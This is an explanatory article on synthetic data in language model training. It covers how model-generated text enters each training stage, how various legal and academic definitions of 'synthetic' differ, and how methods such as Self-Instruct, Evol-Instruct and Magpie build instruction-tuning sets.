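# Synthetic data as a training source for language models: what counts as synthetic, how it is used in instruction tuning and preference data, and how it is disclosed

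## How is a language model trained, and where does machine-generated data enter?

In language model training, synthetic data is material generated by a model or another program instead of written or recorded by people. Definitions differ on borderline cases, but in the most basic case, a model produces text and developers train that model or another one on it. Developers who document their work in detail report using synthetic data at every stage of training, from the initial training on web text to the final adjustments of an assistant.

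A language model reads and produces text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The text a user supplies is the prompt, and the text the model adds is the response. To produce a response, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Sampling means drawing one token at random according to those probabilities, appending it to the text and repeating the process. Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, while near zero the most likely token is almost always drawn. Because of sampling, one prompt can yield many different responses, which is a large part of why models are useful as a source of data. For example, Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) generated new reasoning questions at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.7 in *CoT-Self-Instruct*.

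In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) divide training into pre-training, supervised fine-tuning (also called instruction tuning) and preference fine-tuning. They note that people or models can supply the data for the last two stages. Many recent training recipes add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. An invented question can illustrate the data stored for each stage: "This risotto takes 300 g of rice for four people. How much rice do I need for ten?"

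### Pre-training

A pre-training record is plain text with no separate prompt, response or label, such as a page from a cooking forum where one person asks a question about risotto and another replies. The model predicts each token from the tokens before it. The training program compares the prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make that token slightly more probable. The correct answer is already in the text, so nobody has to annotate the data, and developers can use trillions of tokens.

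Models can also write pre-training text. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a family of six open models, four of which share a pre-training corpus of 22 trillion tokens. The team's pipelines produced roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens for this stage. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes one such pipeline. A program extracts factual statements from Wikipedia articles, then gives each statement and its original context to a model, which turns the statement into a short-answer or multiple-choice question. Given an article on risotto, the pipeline would produce model-written quiz questions about rice, based on facts that people wrote down.

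This stage produces a base model, which continues text. Given the risotto question, it may produce an answer, but it may just as well produce a second question or the rest of a forum page. Developers often add a shorter mid-training stage here, with the same prediction task on more selective data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, whose mid-training set of 100 billion tokens included instructions and worked reasoning to prepare them for later training. The models therefore saw question-and-answer material before instruction tuning.

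### Instruction tuning

Post-training, the work of turning a base model into an assistant, usually starts with pairs of a prompt and a good response.

| Part of the record | Content | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | This risotto takes 300 g of rice for four people. How much rice do I need for ten? | A user, a paid annotator or a model |
| Response | 750 g. Four people need 300 g, which is 75 g each, and ten times 75 g is 750 g. | A paid annotator or a model |

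The training task is still next-token prediction, but the loss now covers only the response. With *x* for the prompt and *y* for the response, training minimises −log π(*y* | *x*), where π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model assigns to the whole response given the prompt. The record carries no label because only responses judged worth imitating are included in the set. A person can make that judgement, but here too a model can do it instead. For its chat data, NVIDIA took opening prompts from public collections of conversations, sampled several responses to each from the Chinese model GLM-5, and kept the one that another model scored highest.

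The instruction-tuning set for Olmo 3's smaller reasoning model contains 2,268,468 examples. Some of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and a chatbot, and others from sets of mathematics, science and programming problems. Ettinger and colleagues used other models, chiefly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, to generate the responses, including the long passages of reasoning before each answer. A model used this way is usually called a generator or teacher, and the model that learns from its output is called a student. Distillation is training a student on a generator's output so that the student acquires the generator's abilities.

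### Preference training

Instruction tuning gives the model only responses to imitate. Preference data also includes responses to avoid, since each example contains a prompt, two or more candidate responses, and a label marking the preferred one.

| Part of the record | Content | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | This risotto takes 300 g of rice for four people. How much rice do I need for ten? | A user, a paid annotator or a model |
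| Candidate response A | 750 g. That is 75 g for each person. | Usually a model |
| Candidate response B | Rice needs vary with appetite, but about 1 kg should be plenty. | Usually a model, sometimes a different one |
| Label | A is better | A paid annotator, a judge model or a fixed rule |

Even a data set that developers describe as human preference data may contain machine-made text, because people often contribute only the last row.

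Developers can use these records in two ways. The older method first trains a reward model, which learns from the labels to give any response a score. Reinforcement learning follows: the assistant generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring responses more probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and works on the stored pairs themselves. It compares the model in training, π, with a frozen copy from before this stage, π_ref. For a prompt with a chosen response *y_w* and a rejected response *y_l*, the program computes

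Δ = log [π(*y_w*) / π_ref(*y_w*)] − log [π(*y_l*) / π_ref(*y_l*)]

and minimises −log σ(βΔ), where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its frozen copy. At the start the two models are identical, so Δ is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of response A and halves that of response B. Then Δ is log 4, and with β set to 1 the loss falls to about 0.22. Only the change relative to the frozen copy matters, so a pair can teach the model something even if neither response is very good.

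Models can generate every part of a preference example, including the prompt, the responses and the label. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) had a model with 8 billion parameters play a user with a randomly drawn persona, then write two candidate responses to the last message. A second, larger model compared the candidates 32 times, in random order, and the majority vote became the label. Ettinger and colleagues skipped the comparison for Olmo 3's reasoning models. They paired a response from Qwen3 32B, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba, with one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, and always marked the larger model's response as better. The label depends only on which model produced the text, so it would stay the same even if the small model answered correctly and the large one didn't.

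### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

For some prompts, a program can test the response, so no human opinion or reward model is needed and the stored record is smaller.

| Part of the record | Content | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | This risotto takes 300 g of rice for four people. How much rice do I need for ten? Give the answer in grams. | An exam or contest author, or a model |
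| Reference answer | 750 | The same author, or a model |
| Response | Absent from the data set | The model in training, afresh at each step |
| Label | Absent from the data set | A checking program: 1 if the answer is 750, otherwise 0 |

Responses of this kind are on-policy, meaning that the model being trained generates them. The model attempts each prompt several times, and the program favours attempts that score above the group's average. If two of eight attempts at the risotto question reach the correct answer, 750, the average reward is 0.25. In the version that Ettinger and colleagues used, the two correct attempts then get a weight of +0.75 and the six wrong ones −0.25. If all eight succeed, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. When training their smaller model, they therefore discarded prompts that it already solved in more than 62.5% of attempts, which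 would surely have excluded a sum as easy as the risotto one.

Checkable tasks include more than arithmetic. The reinforcement-learning set for Olmo 3's reasoning models has 104,869 prompts, and the checks include running code against test cases and testing whether a response follows explicit instructions about its form. About a fifth of the prompts are general chat, however, and a judge model scores those responses between 0 and 1, so the label is again an opinion, this time from a model.

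Models can also supply the problems. Yu and colleagues started from 893 existing questions, their seed data, and prompted a model with a few at a time to write a new question and its answer. Because that answer may be wrong, they had the model solve each new question repeatedly and dropped the question if the most common solution differed from the original answer. This check removes many faulty items, but a mistake that the model makes consistently will pass.

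The newest recipes make this stage harder to distinguish from distillation. After reinforcement learning, NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra with more than ten specialised teachers. The student generates a response, and the relevant teacher gives a probability for each token in it. Training then makes a token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did. The risotto record had a single 1 or 0 for the whole response, but here the label is a number for every token, which no person could supply by hand.

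### Why developers use model output

Cost is the most obvious reason to use synthetic preference data. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a human preference example costs about $1.30, based on what an earlier project paid its crowdworkers. Their synthetic examples cost about 1 cent each for general helpfulness and 2 cents for summaries, including both generation and labeling. At these prices, $1,000 buys 769 human examples or about 98,000 synthetic helpfulness examples. These figures are for crowdworkers and a small generator model. Expert annotators would presumably widen the gap, and a large commercial model would narrow it.

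Some human data is hard to collect for reasons besides cost. Few people write out every step of their reasoning, and fewer still would do so sixteen times for the same problem, as in Olmo 3's largest mathematics source. Yu and colleagues also cite privacy, and Jin and colleagues cite language coverage, since most open preference sets are in English.

Their answer to that shortage also illustrates the third attraction, control over topic and format. They selected 724 subjects from the official catalogue of undergraduate subjects at Chinese universities and had models generate prompts for each. GPT-4 alone generated 27,715 prompts. *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (NVIDIA, 2024) describes a similar approach with 3,000 topics, plus prompts that require a particular form of output, such as three paragraphs or a machine-readable file.

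Controlling how data are generated does not make them realistic. Jin and colleagues warn that simple requests to a model tend to produce uniform data that cover some subjects heavily and others hardly at all. NVIDIA found that responses to its synthetic prompts got higher helpfulness scores on average than responses to prompts from real users. The company attributed this to the real prompts being harder.

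### How much of post-training data is synthetic?

NVIDIA reported in 2024 that models had generated over 98% of the data for instruction tuning and preference training of Nemotron-4 340B. The human contribution was about 20,000 annotated examples, half for instruction tuning and half for training the reward model and for preference training.

Olmo 3, from late 2025, allows a more exact count because its developers published the data. The preference set for its reasoning models has 200,000 pairs, and the two Qwen models produced all 400,000 responses. No person compared any of the pairs, but 40,701 of the prompts, about a fifth, came from real users in the WildChat conversations. The machine-generated share of this data set is therefore 100% by responses and lower by prompts. NVIDIA's 98% is a share of its data as a whole, so it does not show how many of the synthetic examples began with a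 real user's question.

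## What counts as synthetic data?

A figure such as NVIDIA's 98% depends on what the company counted as synthetic, and the field has no agreed rule for that. Frayling, Bharat and colleagues surveyed 44 peer-reviewed articles and 112 public-facing documents for *A Review of Synthetic Data Terminology for Privacy Preserving Use Cases*. They found no universally accepted definition, and authors often assumed readers already knew what the term meant. Existing definitions serve different purposes, from protecting survey respondents to showing which models learned from another model's output.

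### Artificial records that protect privacy

The statistical meaning goes back to 1993, when Donald Rubin proposed that government agencies publish simulated survey records in place of real ones. An agency that has asked households about income and health can't simply release the answers, because someone who knows a few facts about a neighbour might identify their record. Reiter describes Rubin's method in *Synthetic Data*. The agency draws a fresh random sample from the list of households it used for the survey. It has no answers from most of these households, so it fits a statistical model to the real answers and uses the model to fill in plausible values. It does this several times and publishes all the versions. A researcher analyses each version separately, then combines the results, accounting for the uncertainty the simulation adds.

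In the same journal issue, Roderick Little suggested a variant that keeps the real respondents and replaces only some of their values. The US Federal Reserve Board adopted this approach in 1997 for monetary amounts in a survey of household finances, according to Drechsler and Haensch (2024) in *30 Years of Synthetic Data*. They write that, ideally, analyzing the synthetic data from either variant should give approximately the same answer as analyzing the original data. If income rises with years of schooling in the real survey, it should rise at about the same rate in the synthetic one, even where no row describes a real person.

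The technique is closer to language modelling than its purpose suggests. For a synthetic version of its database of American businesses, the US Census Bureau modelled one variable, then a second given the first, and so on:

f(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₚ) = f(*x*₁) · f(*x*₂ | *x*₁) · … · f(*x*ₚ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₚ₋₁)

A language model breaks up the probability of a text in the same way, with each token depending on those before it. But the Census Bureau wanted a faithful stand-in for a specific set of records that it could not legally publish. A developer who asks a model for worked solutions usually has no original to reproduce and wants solutions better than typical web text.

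### Data that people did not directly create

The machine-learning definition does not require a confidential original dataset. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2024) wrote *Best Practices and Lessons Learned on Synthetic Data* for developers who find human data scarce, private or expensive. The paper defines synthetic data as artificial data that "mimics the characteristics and patterns of real-world data" but comes from algorithms, generative models or simulations, "rather than being directly created by humans". Yu and colleagues use nearly the same definition in their work on generated reasoning questions.

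This definition has two conditions, resemblance and origin, but in machine learning "synthetic" mostly means "machine-made". The survey's own examples count as synthetic mainly because of their origin. One project replaced the ordinary labels in existing language data sets with arbitrary symbols, which produced more than 500,000 training examples. A film review might carry a meaningless symbol instead of the label "positive", which is rare in real data. Frayling and colleagues likewise note that data from a language model need not look like a real data set.

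Authors disagree on whether a machine-made label is enough to make data synthetic, as when a model rates film reviews written by people. Liu and colleagues use the term synthetic data for the feedback produced by Constitutional AI, a method in which a model critiques and compares responses using a short list of principles. *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes examples labelled by a teacher model more cautiously, as "a form of synthetic labeling". *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) distinguishes early work, in which models replaced annotators on human-written data, from more recent work, in which models write the data.

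The word "directly" is also hard to apply. Google trained its chatbot LaMDA partly on conversations between crowdworkers and the model. Liu and colleagues discuss these conversations as synthetic data, although people typed one side of each. Their definition sets no threshold for how much human writing would make such data no longer synthetic.

It also does not specify what the data must be for. A 2022 definition from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science, requires that the data be generated using "a purpose-built mathematical model or algorithm" and with the aim of solving a data science task. A travel blog that a chatbot wrote to attract visitors would not meet that definition, even though a machine generated its text.

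### California: artificial data made from seed data

California returned to the statistical meaning in Assembly Bill 2013, a 2024 law on AI training data transparency. The law added section 3110 to the state's Civil Code, and subdivision (e) defines synthetic data generation as a process in which "seed data are used to create artificial data" that share "some of the statistical characteristics" of the seed data. The enacted text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, under *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024).

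The same definition appears word for word in *De-Identifying Government Datasets* (Garfinkel, Near and colleagues, 2023), a federal manual for agencies that want to publish records without identifying anyone. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the manual, and its online glossary entry, *synthetic data generation*, also lists an earlier NIST report with nearly identical wording. The definition was already in the California Legislature's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2024) when the bill was introduced in January of that year. The bill cites no source, but the wording matches too closely to be a coincidence.

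The definition works well for a table of patients, where the real records are the seed data and the artificial records have a similar spread of ages and diagnoses. It also fits the method of Yu and colleagues, whose generated questions had to match the seed questions in difficulty.

The definition is harder to apply to a chatbot's free-form answer. Suppose a user asks how much rice ten people need and a model answers "750 g". If the question is the seed, the answer has few of its statistical characteristics in any useful sense. The seed could instead be the chatbot's training text. Subdivision (c) of the same section gives this reading some support because it describes generative AI as producing "derived synthetic content" that emulates its training data. But then every generative model's output would qualify, and the reference to seed data would exclude almost nothing. The legislature also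 used different terms in the two subdivisions, which suggests that it meant different things.

The bill's history still supports a broad reading. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), an analysis for an April hearing, describes synthetic data as mimicking the statistical properties of authentic data. It then quotes a newspaper report on OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's plan to train models on AI-generated text, so the committee clearly had such text in mind. The California Labor Federation, which supported the bill, understood the provision more narrowly. In a statement quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), it said the public would learn whether developers used collected data to synthesise new data sets. A developer could cite the definition's exact wording to exclude chatbot answers, but the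 Assembly committee's explanation would weaken that argument.

### The European Union: training on another model's output

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form for that summary. Section 2.5 of the template covers synthetic data that a provider creates, or has someone else create, to train its model "directly on the outputs of another AI model". It mentions distillation and alignment in particular, with AI feedback in reinforcement learning as an example of alignment. It excludes "the use of AI models to clean or enrich data", such as writing text descriptions of images.

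The definition concerns a relationship between two models, not whether the data resembles real data. This suits one of its purposes, since the European Commission expects that information about distillation may help companies understand how others have used their models.

The template does not define "directly". The natural reading separates output that becomes training material from output that only helps to prepare it, such as a model's decision to discard a web page. It is debatable whether instruction tuning trains "directly" on a model-written question, because the student model receives the question as input but is not trained to produce it.

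The word "another" is even harder to interpret. The template also covers the provider's own unreleased models, so ownership can't be the test. The difficult case is a model that learns from its own responses. A plain reading excludes the on-policy responses used in reinforcement learning. But a developer can also save a copy of the model, have the copy write a large set of solutions, and train the next version on the correct ones, and it is unclear whether that copy counts as another model. Two laboratories could therefore train on nearly identical text and classify it differently because only one of them stored it before training.

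Excluding enrichment produces a similar oddity, because the template can classify the same sentence in two ways even though a model trained on it may learn much the same thing in either case. Suppose a model describes a photograph as "a pan of risotto on a wooden table". The template treats the sentence as enrichment if a developer attaches it to the image as a caption, but as synthetic data if the model wrote it in answer to a user's question about the photograph and another model trains on that answer.

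### Eleven test cases

The statistical definition excludes most of the cases below because the generated text does not replace a confidential data set. The table therefore compares the other three definitions. Its last column shows which part of each record a machine produced.

| Case | Liu and colleagues | California Civil Code | European Commission template | Synthetic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
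| Model-written answer to a human question | Yes. A generative model wrote it. | Unclear. It need not resemble any seed data. | Yes, if another model wrote it for this training. | The answer |
| Human answer to a model-written question | The question only. | Yes for the question, if the model worked from sample questions. | Unclear. The student reads the question but learns to produce the answer. | The question |
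| Model draft edited by a person | Unclear. "Directly" has no threshold. | Unclear, as for an unedited answer. | Unclear. The student trains on an altered output. | The draft, without the edits |
| Rephrased web page | Yes. A model chose the words. | Yes. The page is the seed. | Probably, unless rewriting counts as cleaning. | The wording |
| Machine translation | Yes. The survey includes it. | Probably. The original text is the seed. | Probably, if the student learns to produce the translation. | The translation |
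| Model-written image caption | Yes. A generative model wrote it. | Unclear. A sentence shares few statistics with an image. | No. The template lists it as enrichment. | The caption |
| Human text selected by a model | No. People wrote it. | No. The process creates no artificial data. | No. Selection is a form of cleaning. | None of the text |
| Program-generated maths problem | Yes. Algorithms count. | Only if the program starts from existing problems. | No, unless the program is an AI model. | The problem and its answer |
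| The model's own attempts in reinforcement learning | Yes. A generative model wrote them. | Unclear. The prompts would have to be the seed. | Probably not. No other model wrote them. | The attempts |
| Human-ranked pair of model responses | Yes for the responses, no for the ranking. | Unclear, as for a single answer. | Unclear. Human-labelled data have their own category. | Both responses |
| AI-written page met in a web crawl | Yes, by origin. | Probably not. The developer generated nothing. | No. Nobody made it to train this model. | The page |

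Some of these verdicts need explanation, starting with the rephrased web page. *From Data to Device* (2026), on a small German-first language model for mobile phones, calls rephrasing "data synthesis" and standard practice. The model's developers took 83.93 billion tokens of web text that they had judged weak as educational material and had Qwen3-8B rewrite each document in the style of an expert textbook, a children's textbook or a blog, which produced 73.33 billion tokens. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) also counts rephrasing as synthetic, but likens one style of it to aggressive filtering. A provider could use that comparison to argue that rewriting is a form of cleaning, which the EU template excludes, but the argument is weak because a filter only keeps or removes existing text, while Qwen3-8B generated every word of the new documents. The underlying facts may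 still come from people, so the table lists only the wording as synthetic.

The effect of machine-translated training data depends largely on whether the translation is the model's input or the output it learns to produce. *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* describes back-translation, a standard way to get more data for translation systems. To train an English-to-German system, developers machine-translate German sentences written by people into English, then train the system to turn that English into the original German. The input is synthetic, but the system learns to imitate only the human writing. If developers instead machine-translate a set of English answers into German and train an assistant on the result, the assistant learns to write like the translator.

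A program can generate a maths problem without a language model. A few lines of code could draw three random numbers, insert them into the risotto question and calculate the answer. The result would count as synthetic under Liu and colleagues' definition, which includes algorithms, but not under the EU template, because the code is not an AI model. The identical problem could fall under the template if a language model wrote it.

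An edited model draft resembles what Garfinkel and colleagues, writing about statistical data, call a partially synthetic data set, in which an agency has replaced some values and kept the rest. They advise agencies to tell readers that some values have changed, but not which ones, since that would undo the protection. For training data, it makes more sense to disclose the specific changes. An annotator who corrects one digit and an annotator who rewrites nine sentences out of ten have both "edited a model draft", and only a record of the changes can distinguish them. None of the definitions includes a threshold at which the text becomes the annotator's own.

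The machine-learning and EU definitions differ most clearly on a model's own attempts at problems. Liu and colleagues include STaR, in which a model writes out its reasoning for each problem and developers train only on the attempts that reach the correct answer. On the plain reading of "another", the EU definition covers these attempts only if a different model trains on them, even though the text would be identical either way.

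AI-written text in a web crawl is synthetic by origin, whether or not the developer knows it. Most pages containing such text are unlabeled, so a developer can honestly report that it generated no synthetic data and still train on a good deal of it.

### Who wrote the prompt, the response and the label?

Most disagreements in the table arise because a single word is used to describe a whole record. It is clearer to ask separately who or what produced the prompt, the response and the label.

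Besides their reasoning questions, Yu and colleagues generated general instructions with a model and compared them with human data from WildChat. In both conditions, they sampled 64 model responses to each instruction and used a reward model's scores to select preference pairs. The "human" data therefore contained human prompts, machine responses and machine labels. Training on the synthetic set gave better results on two benchmarks of general instruction following, which is evidence that model-written prompts can outperform prompts from real users. Neither condition included human answers or human judgement, so the experiment did not test how those compare with synthetic ones.

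The same three questions can describe other data sets:

| Data set | Prompt | Response | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Human" set of Yu and colleagues | WildChat users | A model | A reward model |
| Synthetic set of Yu and colleagues | A model | A model | A reward model |
| Preference pairs of Banerjee and colleagues | A model playing a user | A model | A larger model, by majority vote |
| Preference pairs for Olmo 3's reasoning models | WildChat users for about a fifth, other sources for the rest | Two Qwen models | A fixed rule |
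| Back-translated pairs for an English-to-German system | A translation model | People | None |

Machine-made entries in the label and prompt columns can still depend on human data. A reward model's score is machine-made, but developers may have trained that model on thousands of human comparisons, in which case the score estimates what those people would have preferred. Similarly, a model wrote Yu and colleagues' new instructions, but it started each time from two seed instructions that WildChat users had typed.

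Pre-training text has no separate prompt or label, so whether a page counts as synthetic depends only on who wrote the text. This applies to rephrased pages and to AI-written pages from a crawl.

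## How do developers build instruction-tuning sets from model output?

From 2022 to 2024, the best-known methods for building instruction-tuning sets focused on generating prompts, because human-written instructions were scarce and expensive. Newer open recipes, such as the one for Olmo 3, take many prompts from existing collections and focus on generating responses with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

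### Growing a set from 175 tasks

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, had a model generate most of its own training set. They used GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI with 175 billion parameters. The researchers and their labmates first wrote 175 tasks, each with an instruction and a worked example. Their pipeline then repeated four steps:

1. A program draws eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two from earlier rounds of generation. GPT-3 continues the list with new ones.
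2. GPT-3 labels each new instruction as a classification task or not. In a classification task, the answer comes from a short list of options.
3. GPT-3 writes an input, if the task needs one, and then the output. For classification tasks it writes the answer first and then an input to match.
4. A program discards faulty or repetitive results and adds the remaining instructions to the pool.

Step 3 reverses the order to correct a bias. When GPT-3 wrote the input first for a task such as detecting grammar errors, it usually wrote grammatical sentences, so the set would have contained few examples with errors.

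The filter in step 4 uses ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. A new instruction enters the pool only if it scores below 0.7 against every existing one. "How much rice do I need for ten?" and "How much rice do I need for twelve?" share seven of their eight words and score 0.875, so the program would discard the second. The filter limits repeated wording more than repeated tasks, so "Scale this recipe from four people to ten" would pass, although it asks for the same calculation as the first question.

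The pipeline produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples. One author reviewed a random sample of 200 and found that 92% had an instruction describing a valid task, but only 58% had a correct and acceptable output, and 54% were valid in every part.

Training GPT-3 on this flawed set still raised its ROUGE-L score against the reference answers from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100 on 119 language tasks it had not seen. An OpenAI model trained on human annotations and private user data scored 40.8. Much of the gain probably came from learning the form of an answer. Untuned GPT-3 usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop, and an example with a wrong answer can still teach a model to respond to the request and then stop.

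Wang and colleagues also tested whether more instructions or better responses would improve the method. Human ratings rose as they added instructions up to about 16,000, but barely improved with another 36,000 from the same generator. Better responses helped more. The trained model did 10% better when a stronger OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, rewrote all the outputs for the same prompts.

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) used the stronger model from the start. It kept the 175 seed tasks, simplified the pipeline and had text-davinci-003 write both instructions and responses. The 52,000 examples cost less than $500, or about 1 cent each, and training LLaMA 7B, a small base model from Meta, cost under $100. Alpaca was a clear case of distillation because LLaMA learned from another model's output, whereas GPT-3 had learned from its own.

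Five of Alpaca's developers compared its answers with those of its teacher model without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. With so few comparisons, Alpaca's true win rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 58%, and the raters were judging their own model, so the result shows only that the two models were hard to distinguish on short everyday tasks. Taori and colleagues restricted Alpaca to academic research, partly because OpenAI's terms of use prohibited using its output to develop competing models.

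### Rewriting prompts to make them harder

A generator that imitates simple seed tasks mostly writes simple tasks. *WizardLM* (2023) introduced Evol-Instruct, a method that has a model rewrite existing prompts instead. It started from Alpaca's 52,000 instructions and ran four rounds with ChatGPT as the generator. In each round, a program picks one of six operations at random for each instruction. Five of them make the instruction harder:

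- adding a constraint
- deepening the question
- replacing general terms with specific ones
- requiring more steps of reasoning
- adding complicated input, such as a table or code

The sixth asks for a completely new and rarer instruction in the same field.

In the risotto example, the first round might add that two of the ten guests are children who eat half portions, which changes the answer from 750 g to 675 g. A second round might add the question of how many 500 g bags to buy. In the rewriting prompt, developers request a version only "a bit harder" and usually limit the addition to 10 or 20 words, because a set full of extremely complex instructions would make the trained model worse at ordinary ones.

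Rewriting sometimes fails, so a program removes versions that add nothing or that copy phrases from the rewriting prompt. It also removes an instruction if ChatGPT's response is under 80 words and contains "sorry", a sign that ChatGPT could not answer. This rule limits how difficult the instructions can be, since the student model is never trained on prompts that the generator could not answer. When a rewrite fails, the previous version of the instruction returns to the pool for another attempt in the next round. After four rounds the set had 250,000 instructions.

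The main test compared two models trained from LLaMA 7B on 70,000 examples each. One was trained on evolved instructions, and the other, Vicuna, on conversations people had with ChatGPT and shared online. Ten annotators ranked the answers. The evolved-instruction model's win rate was 12.4 percentage points higher than Vicuna's on a new test of 218 instructions and 3.8 points higher on Vicuna's own test. ChatGPT wrote the responses in both training sets, so the sets differed mainly in their prompts. Because the test compared whole data sets, it can't show which of the six operations mattered. Later results with a newer base model do not show the same advantage.

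### Prompts from an empty user turn

*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) generates instructions without the existing examples that Self-Instruct and Evol-Instruct need to start from. A chat model receives each conversation in a fixed format, with markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The method gives an instruction-tuned model only the marker that opens the user's turn. The model continues the text, and the most plausible continuation is a user's request. A program then puts this request into the normal format, and the same model answers it.

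It is not obvious why this works, because instruction tuning usually computes the loss only on the response and so does not directly train the model to write prompts. Xu and colleagues suggest that models retain an implicit memory of what the requests in their training data looked like.

The method is cheap. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model produced three million examples at 12 cents per thousand, and the 70-billion-parameter version produced one million at $1.10 per thousand. Most of the computing time went into generating the responses. For the larger set, the instructions took 3.5 hours and the responses took 150.

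To test the data, Xu and colleagues trained the same base model, Llama 3 8B, on their own dataset and on earlier ones. The third column below gives the length-adjusted share of answers that a GPT-4 judge preferred to GPT-4 Turbo's. The last column gives scores on GSM8K, a grade-school math test.

| Training set | Examples | Preferred to GPT-4 Turbo | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared ChatGPT conversations | 112,000 | 9.7% | 48.7% |
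| Evol-Instruct | 143,000 | 8.5% | 42.9% |
| WildChat | 652,000 | 14.6% | 48.8% |
| Magpie, from the 70B model, after filtering | 300,000 | 25.1% | 47.9% |
| Meta's own post-training | over 10 million | 22.9% | 71.7% |

Here the evolved instructions did no better than the shared conversations, contrary to the result in *WizardLM*. A Self-Instruct set of 100,000 examples generated by Llama 3 8B scored 7.2% in the third column, while unfiltered Magpie data from the same model scored 22.0%. The Magpie set was three times as large, but size alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because the much larger WildChat set scored lower than Magpie did.

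Meta's chat models wrote the Magpie data, so training Meta's base model on it copied part of the effect of Meta's own post-training. Over half of the requests sought information, few required reasoning, and the GSM8K score stayed far below Meta's. Adding 150,000 mathematics, coding and reasoning tasks raised the score to 63.1%. To obtain these tasks, the researchers placed a description of a specialised chatbot before the empty user turn, which steered the model towards requests of that kind.

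The more recent *ICON²* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also uses the empty turn to generate requests, but instead filters them by the activations they cause inside the model. It keeps requests whose activations align strongly with directions computed beforehand for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness.

### Planning what to ask

A random generator keeps returning to common subjects. One remedy is to choose the subjects first. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) added this step to Self-Instruct. The model lists topics, a program removes duplicates, and the model then writes instructions for a given topic and type of task. NVIDIA's 3,000 topics for Nemotron-4 serve the same purpose, as do the random personas of Banerjee and colleagues, since a caterer and a student on a budget would ask different questions about rice.

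*Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (Davidson, Seguin and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea into Simula, a system that needs only a description of the desired data. Given "cooking questions", for example, a model might propose that they vary by dish, diet and type of problem, then expand each of these into a tree, such as from rice dishes to risotto to mushroom risotto. At each branching point, the model proposes several sets of subcategories, then merges, corrects and completes them in a separate step. A program draws a combination of categories, such as risotto, vegan and scaling a recipe, and the model turns it into a specific request for an example. The model makes some of these requests harder, generates the examples and checks each one against the requirements.

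The second step, in which the model revises its own proposals, improved the trees. The revised trees included 74% to 78% of the categories in expert classifications of the same subjects, while trees the model wrote in a single pass included about half.

Davidson and colleagues also tested parts of the system separately and together. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate up to 512,000 examples for each of five tests and trained a much smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, on the results. Neither drawing from the full depth of the trees nor varying the requests and making them harder within broad categories was reliably better than a simple baseline, but combining the two improved results on every test. The combination takes up to five times as many model calls per example as the baseline, although the better data can save money later because training needs less of it.

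Harder examples helped only when the teacher model could solve them. On GSM8K, where the teacher answered 88% of questions correctly, training on the most complex examples gave 10% higher accuracy than training on the simplest, with 64,000 examples each. On law examination questions, where the teacher answered only 57% correctly, only the simplest examples led to improvement as the set grew. A rewriting method like Evol-Instruct can therefore make data worse if it makes prompts too hard for the teacher.

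A model can also plan each prompt individually. Yu and colleagues had their model reason step by step before writing each new question and while working out the answer. Their experiments separate the effects of these steps. Each row below gives average accuracy on four mathematics and science tests after reinforcement learning that started from the same 4-billion-parameter model.

| Training questions | Number | Accuracy |
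|---|---|---|
| Existing curated questions, used as seeds | 893 | 44.6% |
| Self-Instruct, no reasoning | 5,000 | 42.7% |
| Self-Instruct, reasoning for the answer only | 5,000 | 49.5% |
| Reasoning for both question and answer | 5,000 | 53.0% |
| The same, after the check on answers | 2,926 | 57.2% |
| The same, with more questions | 10,000 | 58.7% |

Reasoning about the answer added 6.8 points, and reasoning about the question added another 3.5. The check then raised accuracy by 4.2 points, even though it discarded two-fifths of the questions. These models learned through reinforcement learning rather than by imitating stored responses, so a wrong reference answer rewarded wrong attempts and penalised correct ones.

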